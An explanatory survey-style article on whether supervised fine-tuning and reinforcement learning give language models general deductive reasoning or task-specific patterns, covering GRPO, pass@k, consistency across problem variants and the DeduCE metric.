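# Do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach language models general deductive reasoning or task-specific patterns?

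## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do, and what would count as general deduction?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies, and reinforcement learning (RL), where the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards the correct ones. Scores on tests of mathematics, programming and logic usually rise afterwards, sometimes steeply. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned a skill in drawing conclusions that works on any problem, or a set of habits that fit the training problems. *DeduCE* (Pandey, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), a study from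 Microsoft Research India, takes the second view of both methods.

A higher test score doesn't show whether training taught a model general deduction, because very different changes in the model can produce it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and compared the two on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. When they forced the base model to begin each response with "Alright", as the RL-trained copy habitually did, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. That recovered about 35% of the gain, though the word carries no information about any problem. In another run, the base model wrote the responses except where the two models' preferred next tokens differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they inserted the trained model's choice,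 which recovered 90.5% of the gain. Those few tokens may still contain real reasoning, since each one affects everything after it (responses nearly doubled in length).

### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

SFT needs pairs of a prompt and a target text. For reasoning, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the practice, the target is a worked solution followed by the final answer. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the target so far, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a prompt x and a solution of n tokens y₁ … yₙ, the quantity to minimise is

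loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model already gives it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. The loss does not measure whether the solution is right, and the same formula applies to a "therefore" as to the decisive algebraic step. A model can lower this loss by learning why each step follows from the last, or by learning how solutions to similar-looking problems tend to go. Yu and colleagues write that training on long solutions compels a model to absorb genuine problem-solving mechanics. The loss does not guarantee this, and their survey lists overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of SFT.

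Many of the worked solutions now come from stronger models, and training on another model's outputs is called distillation. In its classical form, the student matches the teacher's full probability distribution at every token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that replacing this distribution with the tokens the teacher sampled gives exactly the SFT loss, so SFT on a teacher's solutions is a form of distillation that takes less compute. The source of the solutions matters a good deal for what SFT can teach, because a teacher's text may contain methods that the student would almost never find by itself.

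### Reinforcement learning with an automatic check

In RL for reasoning, the model writes its own attempt at a solution (a rollout) without being shown one. A program then compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training aims to maximise the average reward. In the best-known run, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model with no SFT, sampled 16 rollouts per question, and rewarded correct answers and use of a prescribed layout. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

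That run used GRPO, an algorithm that the same company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which average 0.1875. The standard deviation is therefore 0.433, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update makes all the tokens in the two correct rollouts more probable and all the tokens in the six wrong ones less probable. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage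 when fewer rollouts in the group are correct. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

The check covers only the final answer, so every token of a muddled argument receives +1.73 if the argument reaches the right number. A sound argument with an error in its last line counts as a failure.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such problems and keeps sampling until the batch holds only problems with mixed results. RL of this kind therefore gets no direct training signal from a problem that the model never solves. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 16 rollouts about 28% of the time. If the chance is one in ten thousand, only about one in 600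 groups of 16 will contain a success. The model could still improve on the hard problem, because training on easier problems changes the same parameters. Much of the dispute is about whether this indirect improvement happens.

### On-policy and off-policy training

RL researchers call the model that chooses the tokens a policy. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it just generated itself, as in GRPO, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, as in SFT on a teacher's solutions. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) writes the SFT update as an RL update in which the teacher generates the text and every token has a constant advantage of 1. In this form, SFT and GRPO differ in the source of the text and in how the update weights it, and an experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed.

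*DeepSeekMath* includes an early test of this sort, which fine-tuned a model only on correct solutions. In one run, the solutions were sampled from a frozen copy of the starting model, and in the other, from the current model. The two runs performed similarly at first, but the one with fresh samples later did clearly better. GRPO, which also makes wrong attempts less likely, did better still. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) isolates the same factor for distillation. The student continues either its own text or the teacher's, and learns from the teacher's probabilities in both cases. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as combining the sampling of RL with the token-by-token supervision of SFT.

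The source of the training text matters because at test time a model has to continue its own writing, including its mistakes. A student trained only on a teacher's tidy solutions has had no practice at this, and Yu and colleagues report that the mismatch can also damage abilities the student already had. On-policy training avoids the mismatch but depends on what the model happens to produce. Reasons like these are behind the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*.

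### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt, or pass@1, mixes up what a model can do with how often it does it. To separate them, researchers let the model try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They also warned that putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased result. To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, they instead sample n attempts, with n at least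 as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k items. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k attempts that contain no success.

Models with the same average score on a test can have very different chances of solving individual problems. If a model with a pass@1 of 2% has a 2% chance of solving each problem, its pass@100 is 87%. If it always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest, its pass@100 is still 2%.

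Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k at large k to measure a model's reach, meaning the set of problems it can solve at all. This measure can count lucky guesses, especially in mathematics, where bad reasoning sometimes produces the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, at least one solution was sound. On AIME the figure was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, which is reassuring but rests on very few problems. Reach also depends on how many attempts are allowed, and k has no natural upper limit, since even random typing would eventually solve every problem.

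### What counts as deduction

Deduction means deriving only what follows from stated premises by fixed rules. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) excludes all outside knowledge and adds that a reasoner must abstain when the premises do not entail an answer. Pandey and colleagues define deduction formally, using a language of possible statements, a set of inference rules, and a set of premises. The deductive closure is everything that one can reach from the premises by applying the rules repeatedly. Suppose the only rule is that "X leads to Y" and "Y leads to Z" together give "X leads to Z", and that the premises are A→B, B→C, C→F, E→F and F→G. Then the closure includes A→G, by way of B, C and F, and E→G, by way of F. It does not include A→E, because no premise leads to E.

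The same conclusions follow whether A to G stand for species, tax rules or invented words, and a chain of forty links uses the same rule as a chain of four. A general deductive reasoner can therefore handle *any* set of premises, regardless of their subject, their wording or the length of the proof.

No person or program meets that standard without occasional mistakes, and longer proofs leave more room for them. A reasoner that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes a five-step proof about 90% of the time and a twenty-step proof about 67% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall on longer proofs even when the skill is perfectly general. There is reason to doubt that the skill is general when accuracy falls faster than these mistakes can explain, or when it depends on how familiar the problem looks.

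Most benchmarks require more than deduction. Solving an AIME problem also requires translating words into mathematics, recalling theorems, and finding the few valid steps, among many, that lead to a solution. Training can improve any of these skills without changing how well the model draws inferences.

### Three accounts of a rise in scores

On the *pattern account*, post-training teaches a model regularities in the training problems, such as which operations usually go with which phrasing, how solutions are laid out, and roughly how long they are. Learning these regularities helps the model on any test made of similar problems.

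According to the *access account*, the base model could already solve the problems, but only rarely, and post-training makes its successful attempts common. Yue and colleagues defend this account for RL. *DeepSeekMath* had reported supporting evidence a year earlier. RL improved the answer the model gave most often over many samples but did not improve pass@k.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives mathematical support for the access account. Many RL objectives subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution of such an objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales the total to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, correct responses that together had a probability of 2% end up at about 75%. This raises the score greatly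 without adding any new responses, and a response that started at zero stays at zero. In practice, though, the penalty does little to limit training. *DeepSeek-R1* used β = 0.001, at which the formula would turn almost any non-zero chance into near-certainty, and *DAPO* dropped the penalty altogether. Sampling is more likely to be what limits these systems, since a response that is never sampled earns no reward. Li and Liu also draw the practical boundary at what a model can produce within a finite budget.

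On the *new-skill account*, training gives the model a new way of reasoning that carries over to problems unlike the training ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces such capabilities by perfecting the model's performance on small sub-tasks, which the model then chains into solutions absent from the base model.

The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Changed problems | Longer proofs | Many samples |
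|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The gain shrinks as problems depart from the training set | The gain ends near the lengths seen in training | On unfamiliar problems the trained model has no lead at any k |
| Access | The gain holds where the base model already succeeds now and then | The gain extends as far as the base model's occasional successes | The base model catches up as k grows |
| New skill | The gain holds across wording, numbers and subject | Accuracy falls only as fast as slips accumulate | The trained model solves problems that the base model still fails at large k |

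Changed problems and longer proofs mainly test whether an ability is general, while repeated sampling tests whether it is new. An ability can have one of these properties without the other. A base model may already have a general but unreliable grasp of deduction, which RL makes dependable, and a distilled model may acquire a new trick that works on only one type of puzzle.

Long proofs also make it hard to distinguish better access to an existing skill from a new one. Suppose training only raises the reliability of a single step from 90% to 98%. On a forty-step proof, the success rate rises from about 1.5% to 45%, and the base model can make up much of the difference with a hundred attempts. On a hundred-step proof, the trained model succeeds 13% of the time, while the base model has about a 0.3% chance of succeeding even once in a hundred attempts. By the pass@k test, the trained model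 has a new ability, although training only made it more reliable at a step it could already perform.

Different accounts may hold in different cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that RL sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports mixed results. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the model from before RL solved all 29. This test favours the access account because the problems were easy: the model already succeeded in about one attempt in four before RL. The same study also found modest gains that it attributes to reasoning itself, with longer training and in models that had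 room to improve.

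## How can consistency across variants separate deduction from a learned pattern?

A model that has learned a pattern and a model that can deduce may both solve a familiar problem. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the problem so that the same reasoning still solves it, and see whether the model still succeeds.

For example, in knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A says, "B is a knave", and B says, "We are both knights". If A were a knave, A's statement would be false, so B would be a knight. B's statement would then be true, making A a knight, which is a contradiction. So A is a knight and B is a knave, which is consistent with B's statement being false.

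The answer reverses if B instead says "At least one of us is a knave". If A were a knight, B would be a knave, but B's statement would be true, and knaves never say anything true. So A is a knave and B is a knight. Half the text is unchanged, and the method is still to assume a role for A, follow the consequences, and look for a contradiction. A model that had memorised the first puzzle would repeat the old answer.

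*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program that makes such changes automatically. It stores each puzzle as a logical formula in which a person is a knight exactly when that person's statement is true. It then replaces a statement, or one component of a statement, and solves the new formula to make sure that the answer has changed. It can also change only the wording, for instance by renaming people or reordering their statements. Automatic generation makes it practical to test a model on many variants, which is necessary because a two-person puzzle has only four possible answers and a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

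### Origins in two mathematics benchmarks

In 2024, two groups applied this idea to standard mathematics tests, which were probably in the models' pretraining data. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, as short programs that generate variants. One problem is to find the probability that the two E's end up apart when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled, which is 5/7. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of n letters with two E's, so the answer becomes (n − 2)/n. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three variants.

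In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models. Gemma2-9B-it, a small Google model, scored 87% on the originals and 79.1% on the variants, while GPT-4o's score barely changed (95.0% and 94.9%). Changing only the names had little effect, but changing the numbers lowered most models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models don't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. Later work has challenged both the size of these drops and this explanation.

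### Measures of consistency

Xie and colleagues measure how much of a model's success survives a change:

consistency ratio = puzzles solved both before and after the change / puzzles solved before it

They combine this with accuracy in a memorisation score, LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and 50 of those 80 consistently. The consistency ratio is 50/80 = 0.625, and LiMem is 0.80 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.30, which is the share of all puzzles that the model solved but not consistently.

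A low LiMem is evidence of reasoning only if accuracy is high. A model that solves 95 of 100 puzzles, 90 of them consistently, scores 0.05, but so does a model that solves ten, five of them consistently. LiMem can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a model goes from solving 20 puzzles, 5 of them consistently, to solving 80, 50 of them consistently, its LiMem rises from 0.15 to 0.30 while its consistency ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.625. Xie and colleagues saw both measures rise during fine-tuning on their puzzles.

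Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, use up to five variants of each competition problem and report two scores. With K variants, and c equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one,

loose score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

strict score = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K

The loose score is ordinary average accuracy, while the strict score gives credit only when the model answers every variant correctly. Yao and colleagues collect several responses for each variant because a single response can be right or wrong by chance. They then repeatedly draw one response per variant at random and average the results.

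Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, let a model make 16 attempts at each of three variants and count a variant as solved if any attempt succeeds. They then compare the share of problems with at least one solved variant ("any") with the share where the model solved all three ("all"):

fragility = (any − all) / any

The base model Qwen3-4B-Base solved at least one paraphrase for 53% of the problems and all three for 26%, so its fragility was 51%.

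### All-or-nothing scores need a baseline

Two models can have the same loose score of 60% but very different strict scores. If the first has a 60% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, its expected strict score on five variants is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If the second solves the same 60% of problems in every variant, its strict score is 60%. A strict score therefore depends on both accuracy and consistency, and interpreting it requires knowing what score accuracy alone would produce.

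The strict score also drops when a model is only slightly unreliable. Suppose a model solves every version of a problem, including the original, on 90% of attempts. Changing the numbers doesn't affect it, yet its strict score on five variants is 59%. The fair comparison would be with how often it answers the original correctly five times in a row, which is also 59%. Yao and colleagues instead compare the strict score with ordinary accuracy on the original. Part of the large falls they report must come from this, and their loose scores fall much less.

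The same applies to the "reasoning gap" of Srivastava and colleagues. They credited a model with a problem only if it solved the original and all three variants, and accuracy then fell by between 58% and 80%, depending on the model. Gaps this large can arise without near-total memorisation. If a model that has solved the original solves each variant 75% of the time, independently, it will solve all three 42% of the time, which gives a gap of 58%. A gap of 80% would correspond to a success rate of about 58% per variant.

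Fragility has a similar weakness. If a model solves each paraphrase on 5% of attempts, it has a 56% chance of solving any given one at least once in 16 attempts. It will then solve all three paraphrases for about 18% of problems and at least one for 91%, which gives a fragility of 81%. If training raises the success rate to 30% per attempt, fragility falls to about 1%, even though the wording made no difference before or after training. A fall in fragility after post-training may therefore reflect only higher accuracy.

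A model's accuracy can be used to estimate how consistent it would be if its errors were independent. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested nine models on whether mathematical statements were true, using 50 theorems with about six rewordings each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86% and DeepSeek V3 had 96.4%, but Haiku answered only 50% of the theorems correctly in every wording, against 82% for DeepSeek. This 32-point gap is smaller than their accuracies alone would predict. With independent errors, Haiku would have scored about 40% (0.86⁶) and DeepSeek about 80% (0.964⁶). Thomas and Thomas made the same check by shuffling each model's right and wrong marks across all items 10,000 times and recomputing the score. Real scores were about nine points above the shuffled ones on average because errors cluster on particular theorems, as one would expect if some theorems are harder than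 others.

Thomas and Thomas look only at theorems that a model gets right in the standard wording, and count how many it gets wrong in at least one rewording. Of the 43 theorems that all the models got right in the standard wording, DeepSeek V3 failed 4.7% this way and Haiku failed 41.9%. Each rewording is another chance to fail, so 41.9% may mean a failure rate of only about 9% per rewording. But chance doesn't explain the failures. When they sampled eight answers per item, 35.4% of the theorems Haiku got right in the standard wording had at least one rewording that it got wrong in six or more of the eight answers.

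Differences in average scores should also be compared with the variation expected from chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of 100 variants. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts article by Desi Ivanova and two co-authors, shows that chance alone would produce variation this large. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about four points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

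The 100 original questions are subject to the same chance variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on them as exact in their significance test, and they acknowledge that the drops they report would not be significant under the test that Ivanova and her co-authors prefer. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and found a significant change in performance for only 8 of the 20. The other 12 may still have been affected, since 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because results from models tested in the same language are not independent observations of how fragile performance in that language is. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) therefore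 analyses all the results from its 48 models jointly.

### How far a variant is from the training problems

A model can handle one kind of change to a problem and fail on another. The table orders the changes roughly by how much they make a problem differ from those in training.

| Change | Example | What a model could still rely on if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The islanders get new names | The remembered answer, if the puzzle is still recognisable |
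| Numbers | SIXTEEN becomes a ten-letter string | A formula with blanks for the numbers |
| Logical structure | B makes a different statement | A procedure for puzzles of this type and size |
| Length of proof | Eight islanders speak instead of three | A procedure for this type of puzzle at any size |
| Rules | Knights lie and knaves tell the truth | A method for puzzles about liars |
| Subject | Tax rules replace the islanders | Little that is narrower than deduction |

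The order is only approximate, because distance depends on what a model was trained on. Li and colleagues also translate their problems into five languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Translation changes only the wording of a problem, but for a model trained mostly on English it may be a bigger change than new numbers.

An example from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed recipe can pass the near tests. The problem is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten around a table are sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to pick three people and ten sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. A model could store this as "divide the number of people by the number of ways to pick three". That recipe also gives the correct answer for twelve people (12/220, or 3/55), twenty or fifty, so a thousand variants that change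 only the number of people would all test the same recipe.

In the changed version, the three people present in a set order, and each must sit next to the one before. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. The original method still gives 1/12, and so did Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one response. In 20 further attempts, the model was right half the time, and about 30% of its errors came from solving the original problem instead.

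Huang and colleagues had 12 doctoral students write a "simple" and a "hard" variant for each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. The original method still works on the simple variants but not on the hard ones, though the text changes very little. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Most of the 18 models lost only a little on the simple variants. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the gaps of 58% to 80% in the earlier work on MATH and take it as a sign of progress in newer models. Some of the contrast is due to scoring, however, because they used one variant of each kind per problem rather than requiring a model to solve several.

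Fine-tuning can widen the gap between a model's accuracy on problems like its training examples and its accuracy on longer ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their test problems by adding one or two clauses, then fine-tuned the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, built from templates that were not in the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on other problems with one added clause and fell on those with two.

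### Variants that are harder than the original

A drop in accuracy on the variants isn't evidence of memorisation if the variants are harder. The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* are designed to require deeper mathematics as well as a different method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Phi-3.5-mini scored 82.1% on the normal variants, 64.8% with one more clause and 44.8% with two. If each added clause brought the same chance of a slip, accuracy would fall by the same proportion each time, but it fell by 21% and then by 31%. Mirzadeh and colleagues take such accelerating drops as support for pattern matching. In their example, though, the second added clause introduces a conditional discount, which takes more work than another price change. OpenAI's o1-preview showed no such decline (92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%).

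Changing only the numbers can make a problem harder. In one *GSM-Symbolic* template, a child's toys total 62 in the original problem and between 100 and 500 in the variants. Ivanova and her co-authors measured how often two small models correctly add numbers of various sizes. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference equals most of that model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark, but the other 99 templates may differ from this one.

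Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the variants are larger overall. After they adjusted for this, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models. They also asked the models to write a short Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop had persisted through two rewordings of the prompt but disappeared when the model wrote code, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. For two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

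Wrong answers can help to separate memorisation from difficulty. A model that has memorised the original problem should repeat its answer or method, while a model that finds the variant too hard can fail in many ways. Huang and colleagues manually checked 20 errors on the hard variants and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By that estimate, most of the errors had other causes, though the sample is tiny.

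Comparing how a model's score changes from originals to variants on familiar and unfamiliar problems is stronger evidence, because it controls for the difficulty of the variants. Huang and colleagues made variants of both training and test problems from MATH. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training originals but 7.3% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. If the variants had been much harder, its score should have dropped on the test problems too.

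### Faulty variants and consistent errors

A variant must also have the answer the experimenter thinks it has. Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on such problems.

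*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, disputes that these errors show a failure to reason, since a reader may assume that a remark is there for a purpose. The original problems were not public, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new remarks and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each was irrelevant. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed the check, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost no more than two points. However, the check may be partly circular, because a language model decided which remarks were ambiguous and may have removed those that mislead language models.

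Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 of their own machine-written rewordings of logical connectives and found that seven had changed the meaning, typically by turning "if" into "if and only if". Models that correctly rejected those statements were scored as inconsistent.

A model can also be consistent but wrong. LiMem excludes puzzles that the model failed in their original form, so a model that makes the same mistake on every version of a puzzle is not penalized. Thomas and Thomas's theorems were all true, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly without understanding them. To test for this, they wrote a false counterpart to each theorem with one small change, such as a missing condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku still averaged 93.2% and 89.3% across the true and false statements, which rules out the possibility that they simply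 answered "true" every time.

When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, their fine-tuned models solved almost none of the puzzles. The researchers suspect that the models kept treating knights as truthful. A model that did so could make every inference correctly and still get every puzzle wrong, because it would be reasoning from the usual definitions instead of the new ones.

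## What does the deductive consistency metric show about post-trained models?

In DeduCE, Pandey and colleagues give a model the first few correct steps of a solution, let it continue, and check the values it derives from there. This helps show where the reasoning fails on a changed problem, which a wrong final answer doesn't reveal. They conclude that SFT and RL strengthen task-specific patterns rather than general deductive reasoning. However, their comparisons don't isolate the effect of either SFT or RL, and one comparison suggests the opposite conclusion.

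### The metric

With B→D and D→F added to the earlier example, the premises are A→B, B→C, B→D, C→F, D→F, E→F and F→G, and the task is to prove A→G. One correct proof is A→C, A→F, A→G. A model instead writes A→D, A→E, E→G. The first and third statements follow from the premises but the second doesn't, so the proof scores 0.67.

This simple score is a poor measure of how well a model handles more premises. If the experimenter adds A→C and A→F to the premises, only one inference remains, and the model may score higher merely because the proof is shorter. Pandey and colleagues therefore vary k, the number of correct steps they supply, separately from l, the number of hops from those steps to the statement they check.

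DedCons(k, l) = problems where the model gets the statement l hops after step k right / all problems

With k = 1, the model receives A→C. In the reference proof, A→F comes one hop later and A→G comes two hops later. If the model writes A→E and then A→G, it fails at one hop and passes at two, even though it reached A→G through a statement that doesn't follow. The metric compares the model's conclusions with the reference proof but does not check the inferences between conclusions.

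A reference proof is one of several valid routes. A model can correctly write A→D, A→F, A→G when the reference has A→C instead of A→D. To see how often this happens, Pandey and colleagues report coverage, the share of the reference values that the model also derives, which is two thirds in this example. On their grade-school problems, coverage was at least 94% for every model, so alternative routes probably had little effect on the scores there.

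They summarise each model with two numbers. The base value is its consistency at one hop, averaged over k. Decay measures how steeply consistency falls as hops are added. If C is the average consistency at a given hop, and x is the hop number divided by the largest hop number, then

decay = − Σ (x − mean x)(C − mean C) / Σ (x − mean x)²

The decay is the slope of the best-fitting straight line with its sign reversed. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0.890, 0.827, 0.791, 0.767 and 0.708 at one to five hops. The line through these points falls by 0.0424 per hop. Dividing the hop numbers by five makes the slope five times as steep, so the decay is 0.212. An ideal reasoner would have a base of 1 and a decay of 0.

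### The two datasets

The first dataset comes from GSM8K problems, such as finding how many pages Yasna must read each day to finish two books in a given number of weeks. The model under test first solves the original problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then replaces the numbers in the question and solution with named blanks, and writes a Python program that computes the solution's values from those in the question. The pipeline keeps the problem only if the program runs, reproduces the values in the model's solution, and matches the benchmark's answer.

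Next, the pipeline draws new numbers, for example 60 pages, 12 pages and 6 weeks. The program computes 60 + 12 = 72 pages, 6 × 7 = 42 days, and 72 / 42 ≈ 1.71 pages a day. With k = 1, the model receives the question and the sentence that gives the 72 pages, as though it had already written that sentence itself. The model continues from there, and a language model extracts the values from the continuation so they can be compared with the program's. The 42 days count as one hop and the 1.71 pages a day as two.

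These hops are positions in a written solution, and a step doesn't always depend on the one before it. Yasna's 42 days, for example, don't depend on her 72 pages. A score at five hops can therefore involve a chain of fewer than five dependent inferences.

Pandey and colleagues sampled 1,000 GSM8K problems and kept the 165 that passed the checks for all the models they compared. They made ten versions of each problem with new numbers.

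SynDeduct, the second dataset, consists of questions that add and subtract quantities with arbitrary names. A typical question gives Masako = 8, Nalca = 2 and Gassman = 5, followed by more than fifty statements such as "Certain is the sum of Nalca and Masako", and asks for the value of Arvelo. Most of the statements are irrelevant. The solution needs only Certain (10), Irtysh (15), Horstman (−2), Pellicano (−7) and SEPA (25), which give Arvelo = −7 − 25 = −32. The dataset has 1,440 questions, ten for each combination of 1 to 12 supplied steps and 1 to 12 remaining hops. A program generates the questions, so nobody has to reconstruct a reference solution from a model's text.

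### More hops and more premises

On the changed GSM8K problems, every model did worse at five hops than at one. Pandey and colleagues report a drop of 15 to 30%, but the scores in their appendix show a wider range, from 4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 26 for Llama-3-8B. The 4-point drop is about the size of that model's statistical error.

Accumulated errors alone would lower the scores at five hops. The last column below shows the five-hop score each model would get if every step depended on the previous step's result and errors occurred independently at the model's one-hop rate.

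| Model (all instruction-tuned) | One hop | Five hops | Five hops with independent slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.937 | 0.832 | 0.722 |
| Phi-4 | 0.891 | 0.761 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.890 | 0.708 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.541 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.856 | 0.662 | 0.460 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.763 | 0.499 | 0.258 |

All six models did better than this, so the decline is no steeper than ordinary slips could produce, and it gives no sign that the models lose the ability to infer after a few steps. It doesn't show that their skill is general either. Earlier mistakes don't carry over to steps like Yasna's 42 days, and errors probably cluster on the harder problems, so assuming that errors are independent predicts too steep a decline. However, only the longer problems have a fifth hop, and those may be harder throughout, which would exaggerate the measured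 decline.

One of the paper's examples shows how a single arithmetic error lowers the score at several hops. Max has 1,136 toy trains, and his parents give him double that number. Llama-3-8B computed 1,136 × 2 as 2,268 instead of 2,272, then correctly added its result to 1,136 and got 3,404. The metric counts both values as wrong, although the second inference was correct. In the abstract, Pandey and colleagues rule out the propagation of early errors as an explanation for the trends. They are more guarded in the body of the paper, where they find that models usually get the first step right but that later calculation errors are frequent and do propagate.

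Accuracy can fall more steeply with depth on other tasks. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested models on puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing state. Accuracy was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. With a constant error rate per step, 78% at 10 steps would become 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. This accelerating decline would suggest a limit on depth, which they place at around 20 steps, well beyond the five hops on GSM8K.

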